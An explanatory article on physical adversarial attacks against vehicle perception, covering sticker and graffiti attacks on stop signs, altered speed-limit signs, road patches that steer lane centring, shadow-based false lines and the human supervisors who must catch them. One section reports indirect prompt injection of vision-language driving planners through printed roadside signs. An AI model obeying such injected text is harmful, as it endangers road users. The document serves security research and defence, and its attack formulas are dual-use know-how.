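# Physical attacks on vehicle perception and the humans who supervise it

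## How vehicles perceive the road and who supervises them

A physical attack on vehicle perception makes a vehicle misperceive the road by changing the scene or the signals reaching its sensors, without breaking into its software. Security researchers have fooled vehicles with stickers, road patches, projected images, shadows and lasers. Their targets range from cars with driver assistance, whose drivers must keep watching the road, to driverless taxis that can request advice from a remote operator. In both cases a person supervises the vehicle, and much of the disagreement over how dangerous the attacks are is about whether that person could catch the error.

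*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes an early physical attack on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Researchers at Tencent Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, put stickers on the road surface. According to findings quoted by Electrek, the stickers made Autopilot misjudge the lane, and the car entered the oncoming lane. Tesla did not dispute that the attack worked, but said it was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to.

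### From sensor to steering

A sticker can make a vehicle take a wrong turn by causing an error in a chain of software. Sensors record the surroundings, detection software finds objects and lane lines, and tracking software links those detections over time. Planning software then predicts where everything will move and picks a path, which control software turns into steering, throttle and braking. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey in the security field), stress that each stage depends on the correctness of the one before it, so an early error can end up affecting the braking.

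The three main sensors, cameras, LiDAR and radar, measure different things. A camera records the brightness and colour of light as a flat image. It is the only one of the three that can capture the number on a speed sign, but its image contains no distances, so software has to estimate them, either from a single picture or by comparing the pictures from two lenses set side by side (a stereo camera). LiDAR measures distance directly by timing reflected laser pulses. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, to an object 30 metres away and back. Many such measurements form a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional coordinates that records the shape of objects but not their colour. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and direction more coarsely than LiDAR, but it also measures how fast an object is approaching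 or receding, and it keeps working in fog and rain.

LiDAR and radar detect objects by sending out a signal and processing its echo. If another transmitter produces a signal that resembles an echo closely enough, the sensor reports an object where there is none. Feeding a sensor a false signal that it processes as real is called spoofing.

Manufacturers combine these sensors in very different ways. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no LiDAR on recent Teslas, compared with 13 cameras, 4 LiDAR units and 6 radars on the current vehicles of the robotaxi company Waymo. If a sticker fools a camera, the Waymo vehicle can check the camera's output against LiDAR, but the Tesla can't, so an attack result from one vehicle is weak evidence about the other.

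Detection software typically gives each object a box, a label and a confidence score, and discards any object that scores below a threshold. An attacker can therefore hide an object just by pushing its score below that threshold. But a wrong detection does not always cause a wrong manoeuvre. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), another survey of the same type, traces how errors persist or disappear in the later stages of processing. An error in a single camera frame may never affect braking, and data from a second sensor may override it. The later stages can also make an error worse.

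In their example, an attacker spoofs LiDAR to create a "ghost" car. Modern sensors make it difficult to place the ghost right in front of the victim, where it would trigger hard braking at once. Placing it farther away is easier. If the ghost appears to move consistently over many frames, the tracking software treats it as a vehicle and the prediction software projects its course into the victim's path. The planner then brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision.

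Zhang and colleagues assume a vehicle built from separate modules and exclude designs in which one network turns sensor data into driving commands. They warn that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee that the whole vehicle will cause harm. This warning matters because most studies do not follow an attack through to the vehicle's behavior. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, only 15 included any real-world testing.

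### Why a pattern can fool a network and not a person

Detection usually relies on a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers show it labelled pictures and adjust the values until its outputs match the labels. This process doesn't require the network to use the same cues as people. A person recognises a stop sign by its red octagon and the word on it. A network may also rely on faint patterns of texture that happen to go with the label "stop sign" in the training pictures. Someone who disturbs that texture without changing the octagon can therefore change the network's output while people still recognise the sign.

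Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave this account its best-known form in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call such regularities non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label very well, break under small changes, and mean nothing to a human viewer. In one experiment, they slightly altered photographs so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. A dog altered to be classified as a cat was labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. A new network trained only on these pictures classified unaltered photographs with some success. Only the alterations connected the training pictures to their labels, so they must have carried real information about the labelled classes.

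Brittle features do not explain every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes what it calls adversarial bugs, inputs that exploit a blind spot in one particular trained network without using any such feature. Two networks trained on similar pictures may well have learned the same brittle features, so a pattern made against one has a fair chance of working against the other. There is less reason to expect this when the pattern exploits a blind spot peculiar to one network.

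Some physical attacks hardly involve machine learning. A spoofed laser echo corrupts the measurement before any neural network processes it, and some methods of computing distance from two lenses use no neural network but still make errors on repetitive patterns.

Physical attacks differ from hacking in the usual sense. A software intrusion needs what Gupta and Passerone call privileged access, the ability to change stored data, models or code, and a manufacturer can fix the vulnerability once it knows about it. In a physical attack, the road is misleading but the software runs exactly as its makers built it, so there is no intrusion to detect. Keen Lab's project included both kinds of attack. Besides using the stickers, its researchers took over a Tesla's steering with a gamepad, which MIT Technology Review reported as a separate method. Tesla answered that it had fixed the main vulnerability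 behind the gamepad attack with updates in 2017 and 2018, but it offered no such fix for the stickers.

### What attackers aim for and what they know

Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *TPatch*, sort attacks by the error they produce, and their three names have wide use.

A hiding attack makes the vehicle miss something that is there. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a paper on defences, gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that misses a pedestrian. It assumes the attacker can alter one patch of the image, small enough that a human can still recognise the object. The patch need not be on the object, and earlier attacks had worked with a patch some distance away.

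A creation attack makes the vehicle perceive something that is not there. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes posters that look like ordinary road surface to a driver but cause camera-based detection software to report an obstacle where they lie.

In an alteration attack, the vehicle detects a real object but misperceives it. Zhu and colleagues use the term for misclassification, where one object is taken for another, but it also fits errors of position and distance. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used repeating patterns to falsify the distance that stereo cameras estimate. On one commercial camera, they could make a real obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real-world driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking.

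The categories overlap for lane markings. A false line on the road is a creation, but it is also an alteration because it misleads the vehicle about where its real lane runs.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its internal values, and can calculate how each small change to a pattern would shift the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no inside knowledge and must either watch how the system responds or build the pattern against a different model and hope it also works on the target. An attack that relies on partial knowledge is called grey-box. Black-box results are better evidence of the danger on real roads, since few attackers have access to a manufacturer's model. Khan and colleagues found black-box attacks mostly in work on cameras, while work on LiDAR and radar tended to assume white-box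 knowledge.

A test by the security company McAfee shows what a black-box attack can look like. According to McAfee's description, which InsideEVs reproduced, the camera system of a Tesla Model S read an altered 35 mph sign as 85 mph, and the car sped up by itself. Fortune (2020) reported that a newer system from Mobileye, the camera's supplier, did not show the same weakness, and that the researcher behind the wheel slowed the car safely. However, the researcher was running the experiment, knew the sign was false and was waiting for the car to react to it, and so was about as alert as a human supervisor can be.

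### Who has to watch, and when

What an ordinary driver must do depends on the car's level of automation. SAE, an engineering standards body, defines these levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Three of the levels in between matter most here.

A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. According to SAE's wording, as printed in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), a person is driving whenever these features are engaged, even with their feet off the pedals, and "must constantly supervise" them. Autopilot in the Keen Lab case was a Level 2 system, so Tesla's reply accurately described the driver's duty, which drivers may or may not perform.

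At Level 3, the person may stop watching the road but must take over when the vehicle requests it. Inside Autonomous Vehicles notes that the vehicle may allow at least a few seconds for this. The arrangement works for problems the vehicle can detect, such as a failed sensor or the end of the road type it can handle. It works poorly against a successful attack, because a vehicle that misperceives the road with high confidence detects no problem and so gives the driver no warning.

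A Level 4 system drives itself within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city, and nobody on board has to supervise it or take over.

These levels involve several supervisory jobs that are easily confused. The supervising driver is the ordinary owner of a Level 2 car, with no special training. A safety driver is a trained person whom a developer puts in a test vehicle to take over when it errs, whatever level of automation the developer hopes to reach. McAfee's researcher was in effect doing this job. The other two jobs are remote, and the 2021 revision of SAE's standard defined them separately. In remote assistance, a distant operator advises a vehicle that keeps control of its own driving, for instance about which way to go around a blocked street. In remote driving, the distant operator steers, brakes and accelerates. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021)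 points out that remote driving is therefore not really automated driving, since a human does the whole task from elsewhere.

The difference between a remote driver and a remote assistant matters a great deal during an attack. A remote driver sees the road on a screen and controls the vehicle directly. A remote assistant, who may be serving several vehicles, generally steps in when a vehicle meets a situation it cannot resolve. During a hiding attack, the vehicle's software detects no such situation. A creation attack is more likely to bring in the assistant, because a vehicle that has stopped for a phantom obstacle may well request help.

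People who supervise automation for long periods can become complacent, checking it less because it has usually been right. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental work and tied complacency to attention: it appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one. On this account, complacency is more a way of dividing attention than a character flaw, and on most days a fairly sensible one. A driver who has checked the lane-keeping a thousand times and found it correct gains little from checking again, and so may not be checking when an attack comes.

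### Notice, understand, act

As Tesla replied in 2019, a driver can turn the wheel. But the driver must first notice that something is wrong and understand what it is, early enough to act before harm is unavoidable.

Attacks are hard to notice because attackers benefit from making the cause look ordinary. When a poster passes for asphalt, the first sign of the attack may be the car moving unexpectedly. An attack that hides a pedestrian from the car's perception system may not change how the car moves at all. The driver can see the pedestrian, but has to notice that the car isn't slowing down.

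To understand what is happening, the driver has to decide whether they or the car made the mistake. When a car brakes hard on an empty road, the driver may reasonably wonder what they missed that the sensors detected. Trusting the car is wrong in this case, although it would be right on most other days.

The time for all this is limited:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm is unavoidable*

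The time on the right-hand side ends at the last moment when steering or braking could still prevent the crash. For example, a car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.7 metres wide, has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If a false lane line makes it drift sideways at one metre per second, it reaches the real line in about 0.9 seconds. At 100 km/h, it travels about 25 metres in that time.

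## Stickers, patches and fake road signs

Traffic sign recognition software finds and identifies road signs in a car's camera images. Many cars show the result as a symbol on the dashboard, and some also use a detected speed limit to set their cruise control. Signs stand unguarded beside public roads, so an attacker can alter one or put up a fake one without going near the car.

### The stop-sign experiments

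In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues made neural networks classify a real stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting black and white stickers on it. Earlier researchers had mostly altered digital images, where a change can be too faint to see and can cover the whole picture. On a street, a camera can't register very faint changes, and the attacker can alter the sign but not its background. Printers also get some colours wrong, and the sign looks different as the car approaches.

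Each of these difficulties has its own place in the team's formula. Their method searches for the change to the sign, δ, that makes this sum as small as possible:

average over views *i* of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), target) + λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS

The first term, the target loss, measures how well the change misleads the network. In it, xᵢ is a picture of the sign from one viewpoint, f is the network, and J measures how far the network's output is from the label the attacker wants, such as "Speed Limit 45". Tᵢ rotates and scales the change to match the view. The term averages J over many pictures, including real photographs from different distances and angles and computer-made variations on them, so a pattern that works from only one spot scores poorly.

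The mask M is a grid with ones where the attacker may alter the sign and zeros everywhere else, which keeps the pattern off the background. The team also shaped the mask to resemble graffiti, which most people ignore. The term λ‖M·δ‖ penalises the size of the change, so a larger λ gives a subtler pattern. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the distances to all the printable colours, so a printable colour adds zero to the score.

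The team tested two networks it had built. In the laboratory, they photographed altered signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, up to 40 feet (12 metres) away. The first network labelled a full-size printed poster of an altered stop sign "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 cases. It did the same for a real stop sign with abstract sticker shapes on it. Stickers shaped like graffiti words succeeded in 10 of the 15. The team then filmed the signs with a smartphone from a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The poster succeeded in every frame and the abstract stickers in 84.8%. On the second network, similar stickers succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the drive-by frames. Some margins were thin. At one close-range angle, the false label scored 0.37 and "stop" scored 0.31.

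These experiments tested classifiers, and no vehicle acted on their output. A classifier labels a picture that already shows little except the sign, and the team cropped each picture by hand. With random cropping, one network gave the intended label about 70% of the time and the other about 60%. The attack was white-box, and the team left open how well it would work in a black-box setting.

A car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in the whole scene before labelling it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection the same year, using data that Eykholt's team had shared. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, still judged that such signs posed no danger to detectors at that time, but Eykholt and colleagues had already reported that an improved version of their method fooled a detector.

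### A speed limit of 85

The McAfee test in which a Tesla read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph began as an attempt to replicate this kind of research. According to McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the company's researchers first designed stickers to fool their own classifier, which was connected to a webcam. They then tried the stickers on a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with Tesla's first hardware package, which used a Mobileye camera and EyeQ3 chip. The stickers worked almost immediately. The team then removed them one at a time, and the effect persisted even when only one short piece of black tape was left.

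By then the attack no longer depended on an optimised pattern. The tape altered a digit, and the commercial camera was easier to fool than the laboratory webcam. Many people who saw the sign did not realise that anyone had changed it. According to Claims Journal (2020), Mobileye replied that such a modification can fool human drivers too. That is a fair point about the sign itself, but a driver who misread it would probably doubt that an ordinary 35 mph road had a limit of 85.

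The car accelerated because of Speed Assist, a Tesla feature from 2014 that could pass the detected speed limit to the cruise control. According to McAfee, this seemed possible only on the first version of that cruise control, and only when the driver switched it on in a particular way. Mobileye's newer camera seemed unaffected, but McAfee called its testing very limited. The newest Teslas of the time had no Mobileye equipment and did not appear to read signs. Fortune noted that manufacturers were also adding map data with the correct limits, which a car can use to check the camera's reading.

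### Published attacks on production cars

Tests on a laboratory network and two old Teslas are weak evidence about cars in general. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the first large-scale test of whether published attacks work on commercial systems. They used four cars from a list of five: a 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and a 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They did not reveal which four they used or which result belongs to which car. Car 1 recognised only stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 recognised only speed limits, and Car 2 recognised both.

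The team concentrated on hiding attacks and chose three published methods that had already worked on networks they weren't designed against. One was the detector version of Eykholt's attack, and the others dated from 2019 and 2022. Nobody had released the code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three after consulting the original researchers. They made each pattern against one of two public detectors and then tried it on the cars, which is a black-box attack. This gave them six patterns for each sign, which they tested on five pairings of car and sign, for 30 combinations. The team drove past each altered sign three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure in afternoon sun. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

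In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed every time. In the other two, both against Car 2's stop-sign function, it succeeded every time. That means 6.67% of the attempts succeeded, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar networks. Neither successful method could hide a speed limit sign from Car 2. The 2022 method failed on all four cars, although its inventors had reported success against a commercial vehicle.

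A published attack can reliably defeat the sign recognition in a car on sale today, but an attacker has little way of knowing which car is vulnerable because manufacturers keep their networks secret. Wang and colleagues could only speculate about why Car 2 was vulnerable. One possibility is that its maker tuned the detector to avoid false alarms. Such a detector needs stronger evidence to report a stop sign, so a smaller disturbance would be enough to hide one.

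They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That looks too high, because it counts all sales of the five brands on the list, as if every model from a brand had the same system. They tested one car from each of four brands.

### Why a fake sign is easier than a hidden one

While investigating the failures, Wang and colleagues found that three of the cars keep signs in memory. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. In every run, Cars 2, 3 and 4 responded as if the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking software keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most. Wang and colleagues call the longer memory spatial memorisation. The system stores a sign's type and location until the car has passed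 that location, however long this takes. The design makes sense, since a stop sign still applies when a lorry blocks the view of it.

Because the car stores the signs it detects, an attack that hides a sign must work at every moment when the car could otherwise detect it, while a fake sign has to fool the car only once.

Suppose a car travels at 12 metres per second (about 27 mph), its camera can read a sign from 30 metres away, and the system must detect the sign for half a second to store it. The car covers 6 metres in half a second, so it has five chances to store the sign before passing it. An attack that hides a sign 90% of the time on each chance has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, probability of hiding it on all five. A fake sign that works only 10% of the time on each chance has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, probability of being stored at least once.

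| Success on each chance | Real sign stays hidden | Car stores the fake sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 90% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 98% | 90% | over 99.9% |

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each of *m* chances, a real sign stays hidden with probability *pᵐ* and a fake one gets through with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵐ*. The number of chances, *m*, is the detection distance divided by the distance the car covers while storing a sign. Wang and colleagues use a fuller version in which *p* varies with distance.

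Their version gives much lower success rates for published attacks. In white-box tests, the detector version of Eykholt's attack hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated success over a whole approach was 6.6%. It worked in nearly all frames beyond 20 metres from the sign, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. For the 2019 method, the estimates on networks it was not designed for were 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for creating one.

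The multiplication treats each chance as independent, which is doubtful. The pattern and the light are the same throughout an approach, so an attack that works at one moment will probably work at the next, which makes hiding somewhat easier than the formula suggests and faking somewhat harder. At 5 mph, the speed of the rooftop tests, the car in the example would have about 27 chances instead of five, and the 90% hiding attack would succeed only about 6% of the time. Hiding was therefore probably harder in the tests than it would be in normal driving.

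Spatial memorisation cannot explain all the failed attacks either. Car 1 lacked it but still recognised the stop sign under all six patterns, and Car 2, the only car on which any attack succeeded, had it.

Whether alteration attacks such as Eykholt's and McAfee's succeed depends on how a system handles conflicting readings of a sign. If it keeps the first reading, the attack has to work from far away, but if later readings replace earlier ones, a false speed limit has to work close up. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

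### Pictures that a car reads as signs

If it is easier to make a car detect a false sign than to hide a real one, a picture that only the car takes for a sign should work well. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) made such pictures with a text-to-image (T2I) generator. They asked it for a road sign with something else, such as a ghost, in place of the wording. An automated search then adjusted the picture until a detector identified it as the intended sign. The results look like logos or street art and could be displayed on a billboard or the back of a van.

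Outdoors, at up to 30 metres, the detector reported the intended sign in 83.3% of video frames. Fake speed limits succeeded in over 96% of frames in sun, cloud and darkness. The success rate for fake stop signs fell from 85.4% in sun to 47.8% at night. A car with spatial memorisation would still be likely to store a stop sign detected at the lower rate.

The team then drove two production cars from leading brands past the pictures, ten times for each arrangement, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. A false 5 km/h limit or a false "Children Crossing" warning appeared in 97% of runs. The gap between this and the 6.67% for hiding attacks is expected from the arithmetic, but the comparison isn't controlled, since the cars, the signs and the way of making the patterns all differed. The two studies also share two authors, Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen, so the result isn't independent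 confirmation.

A symbol on a car's display also does not show that the car would make a dangerous manoeuvre, and Ma and colleagues did not report whether the production cars slowed down. They tested this in simulation, where a fake stop sign stopped the vehicle in all ten runs. Earlier patterns never stopped it, mainly because the detector recognised them only at short range, too late to affect the vehicle's decisions.

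In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the team's picture showed a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, and 41% thought it showed something they might see in daily life. In a separate test with 100 people, the team removed one feature of a stop sign at a time. People did worst without the text, recognising a stop sign in only 19% of cases. The text seems to matter least to the detector, which still reported a stop sign in 82% of those pictures, compared with 62% of the pictures without the usual shape.

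### Text that a car follows as an instruction

Some newer driving software has nearly the reverse problem, because it does process the words on signs. A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in pictures and text and produces text. Researchers are testing these models as vehicle planners, hoping they will cope with unusual scenes. Words on a roadside sign reach the same model as the developer's instructions, so the model may treat them as instructions too. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. UC Santa Cruz (2026) describes work led by one of its professors as the first academic study of such attacks through the surroundings of a vehicle or robot.

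*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) attacked DriveLM, a research system that puts a series of questions about six camera images to a vision-language model and derives a driving action from the answers. It tested DriveLM with OpenAI's GPT-4o, since superseded, and with InternVL, a smaller model with public weights. The signs were inserted into street scenes that had not been used to design them. GPT-4o chose the attacker's action in 82% of cases, against 2% with no sign. For InternVL the figures were 51% and 33%, so much of that model's error was unrelated to the attack.

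They also printed signs for a test in which another vehicle blocked a small robotic car, so the right decision was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o ordered the car forward in 4% of tests. With a sign telling it to proceed, the rate rose to 88% when the sign was on the blocking vehicle and 92.5% when it was at the side. The model's written explanation listed the obstacle and the risk of a collision, then cited the sign as "suggesting it is safe to move forward." In a street scene with pedestrians on a crossing, an attack sign changed GPT-4o's decision from braking to turning left, which it explained as following the traffic signals.

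Some simple signs failed, and the model stopped for pedestrians as it should, but signs with the same word in different colours succeeded. Burbano and colleagues found effective signs by querying the model repeatedly, and they assume the attacker knows the developer's standing instructions to the model. Both models were general-purpose, and the team did not test any production cars.

A vehicle has to work out which text applies to it, so making it ignore all text would not solve the problem. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gives two cases from edited street photographs. A model told to drive ahead turned right because a billboard advertisement said "TURN RIGHT". When told to drive forward past a "Road Closed" sign, the model did so. Burbano and colleagues point out that a vehicle may also have to respond to a stranger holding up a sign at roadworks. The weakness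 is common in vision-language models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 of them in which misleading text in a picture reduced accuracy by 26% on average.

### What the driver has to go on

A driver can still read most of these signs. Eykholt's stop sign had the word "STOP" on it, and the patterns that defeated Car 2 left the stop sign recognisable to a person. In a car that only displays signs, the driver's main clue is therefore a mismatch between the dashboard and the signs on the road.

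That clue is easy to miss. When an attack hides a stop sign, the dashboard shows nothing, just as it does on any stretch of road without one. In the cars that Wang and colleagues tested, the speed limit symbol appeared only when the car was about halfway past the sign, so the driver had to compare it with their memory of the sign. A fake sign produces a symbol with no visible source, and the driver may assume they missed a real sign. McAfee's tape made the sign itself misleading, so the only clue was that 85 mph made no sense on that road.

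If the car acts on the false sign, the driver also feels it brake or accelerate, but by then has less time to correct it. A vision-language planner might give even less warning, because the driver would see only an ordinary advertisement before the car turned right.

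## False lane markings and road-surface patterns

Lane centring keeps a vehicle in the middle of its lane by steering according to the lines it detects. A false lane line can therefore turn the steering wheel, whereas a fake speed limit often changes only a symbol on the dashboard.

### From camera image to steering command

Much of the research on lane centring uses OpenPilot, an open-source Level 2 system that owners can install in many ordinary cars. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes how it steers. Twenty times a second, a neural network takes a camera image and estimates the positions of the left and right lane lines and a path for the car. The software fits a smooth curve to each of the three and averages them into a desired path, giving more weight to estimates with higher confidence. A controller then calculates the steering angle that best follows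 this path, and the system sends steering commands 100 times a second.

Each command can change the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees. Five commands fit between two images, so one false image can turn the steering by at most 1.25 degrees, even if the controller's target is 90 degrees. At 45 mph, that moves the car sideways by up to 0.3 millimetres before the next image arrives. An attack therefore has to work on many images in a row to push a car out of its lane.

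If a false lane marking or road-surface pattern makes a car steer off course, the error grows quickly. The steering angle determines how fast the car's heading changes, and the heading determines how fast the car moves sideways. While the steering angle keeps increasing at its maximum rate, the sideways distance grows roughly with the cube of the time, so an attack that lasts twice as long moves the car about eight times as far.

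Each movement also changes the next image. In normal driving, this keeps the car in its lane. If the car drifts left, the lane appears farther to the right in the next image, and the controller steers back. To overcome that correction, a pattern on the road must bend the path to the left when the car is in the middle of the lane, and again when it is slightly farther left and pointing in a slightly different direction. A test in which the vehicle's reactions change its next sensor inputs is called a closed-loop test.

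### Keen Lab's false lane

Before the 2019 test in which stickers led a Tesla into the oncoming lane, Tencent Keen Security Lab tried to make Autopilot miss a real lane line. When the researchers fed altered images directly into the car's computer, heavy changes stopped Autopilot from detecting the line, but light ones had almost no effect. They then put patches around a real line on the road. The line disappeared from the car's display, but the researchers judged that a driver would notice even the smallest change that worked. They suspected that Tesla had trained Autopilot's network on many broken and partly covered lines, which would have made it good at recognising a line from fragments.

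That strength made it easier to create a false line than to hide a real one, as with road signs. The researchers put a few small stickers on the ground in an intersection, and the car detected them as a continuation of the line on its right. Halfway across, the car mistook the left-hand line of its proper lane for the right-hand one and drove into the oncoming lane.

Keen Lab concluded that the car steered by its camera's lane detection alone. Software that also checked which side of the road the lane led to could have rejected the false lane. Keen Lab tested one 2018 version of Autopilot at an intersection it had prepared and gave no success rate, so the test is weak evidence about current Teslas.

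### The dirty road patch

The stickers lay where there were no real lane lines to compete with them, but Sato and colleagues attacked roads that had lane lines. They designed a patch that looks like a stained road repair, using only shades of grey darker than the lane markings. Where the patch covers a real line, they redrew the line on top so that a person still sees the correct lane.

The stop-sign attacks of Eykholt and colleagues changed the score for a label, but a lane detector produces curves. Nor could the team easily aim at the steering angle itself. Its search has to calculate how each small change to the patch affects the result, and the steering controller doesn't allow that calculation. They therefore aimed at the step just before it, the desired path. In simplified form, the search looks for the patch that makes this quantity as large as possible:

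sum over images *t* and distances *d* of ρₜ′(*d*) − λ‖Δ‖

Here ρₜ(*d*) is how far the desired path lies towards the attacker's chosen side at distance *d* ahead of the car, and ρₜ′(*d*) is the path's slope at that distance. A path straight ahead has zero slope everywhere, so a larger sum means a path that bends more. Δ is the pattern added to the patch, and the λ term keeps it faint, as in the stop-sign formula.

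The images *t* also depend on the patch, because it changes where the car goes. Driving a real car for each of thousands of trial patches would be impractical, so the team simulated the drive. They took a recording of a normal trip along the road and inserted the trial patch into the first image. OpenPilot produced a steering command from that image. A motion model that treats the car as a bicycle, with one front and one rear wheel, then calculated the car's new position and heading. The team shifted and rotated the next recorded image to match, and repeated the process to the end of the recording. The search then adjusted the patch and started again.

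This step made a large difference. When the team skipped calculating the drive and instead optimised patches for many viewpoints around a single image, much as Eykholt and colleagues had done for signs, the patches succeeded in 50% of scenarios at the largest size and 0% at the smallest. The full method succeeded in 100% and 66%. The team also tried drawing a solid white line in the same area, a stronger version of Keen Lab's idea. The best placement succeeded in 54% of scenarios at the largest size and 2.5% at the smallest, so a false line is much less effective where there are real ones too.

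### What was real in the patch tests

The main evaluation used 40 recorded clips from a Toyota RAV4 in California, half from highways and half from local roads. Each clip was tested with one attack to the left and one to the right, for a total of 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the car reached the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds, which the team used as an average driver's reaction time. The faintest patches succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios, in 0.903 seconds on average. Two versions that were easier to see succeeded in all 80, slightly faster. In a survey, most people said the patch would not make them take over from the car.

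At 20 images a second, 0.903 seconds is only about 18 images, but the car needed to move just 0.735 metres on the highway and 0.285 metres on the narrower local roads to touch a lane line. Touching a line does not always cause a crash. Separate tests covered collisions and whether a printed patch would work.

| Test | Patch | Vehicle | Did the car's movement change the next image? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
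| Recorded drives | Inserted digitally | Calculated | Yes, by shifting recorded images | Left the lane in 97.5% to 100% of scenarios |
| Miniature road | Printed on paper | None, only a camera on a tripod | No | Steering command of 24.5° to the left, against 0.9° to the right without the patch |
| Driving simulator | Simulated | Simulated | Yes | Hit a barrier or an oncoming truck in every run |
| Toyota Camry | None | Real | No | Hit cardboard boxes in 10 of 10 runs |

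The miniature-road test shows that the pattern still works when it is printed and viewed through a real camera. The steering command stayed between 20 and 25 degrees to the left under 12 lighting conditions, from about a dark, overcast sunset to a cloudy midday. In the simulator, cars that started off-centre first steered correctly back towards the middle of the lane, and then the patch made them steer out of it. However, the simulated patch was about twice as long as the largest one in the recorded drives.

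In the Camry test, the researchers changed OpenPilot's code to replace the detected lane lines with false ones saved from the simulator, rather than putting a patch on the road. They then drove at about 28 mph. The car hit the boxes every time, despite its automatic emergency braking, and never touched them in ten runs without the attack. This shows that a real car will follow false lane data into an obstacle, but not that a patch would keep producing such data as the car moved, because the false lines came from a saved sequence regardless of what the camera recorded.

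The team therefore tested each stage of the attack but never all of them together, a gap it acknowledges. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the patch result alongside a finding that attacks can fool a detector more than 70% of the time and still have no effect on the complete driving system, and it therefore calls for closed-loop tests on real hardware. The simulator results make the patch less likely to fail in this way, but a simulated road and camera are still cleaner than real ones.

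The attack is also white-box, and it requires a recording from the target road and a car travelling at the speed limit with no vehicle close ahead. Some of these conditions need not hold exactly. The patches still succeeded in 95% of scenarios when the team added random errors that put the car an average of one metre from its predicted positions. Patches made for one version of OpenPilot's network worked on two others 63% of the time on average. The team did not test any other manufacturer's system.

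Attackers can also use patterns on the road surface to target a vehicle's braking. The road-like posters in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* worked in both digital and physical tests. A vehicle might brake hard for one even if its lane detection worked perfectly.

### Lines made of sunlight

In *Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Mitra and colleagues (2024) created false lane markings without putting anything on the road. They blocked sunlight so that narrow bright strips, which they call negative shadows, remained inside a shadow. Lane detectors identified the strips as painted lines. The current version of the paper, from 2026, includes a test with a real car.

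Lane markings are narrow and brighter than the road around them, and so is a strip of sunlight in the shade. To test whether this contrast caused false detections, the team took false lines that three lane detectors had mistaken for lane markings and digitally reduced the contrast inside them, without changing their shape or position. The false detection disappeared in 99.3%, 99.1% and 84.4% of cases, depending on the detector. The same adjustment to another part of the road removed it in at most 18.1% of cases. This is good evidence that contrast is the main cause, but contrast alone is not enough. Of 2,000 patterns with strong contrast, only 403 produced false detections in the most vulnerable detector and 211 in the least vulnerable.

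The team used a black-box search to find effective patterns, repeatedly keeping the best candidates and recombining them. They then connected OpenPilot, which had not been used in the search, to the driving simulator CARLA and tried to make the car miss a left turn, drift into oncoming traffic or leave the road.

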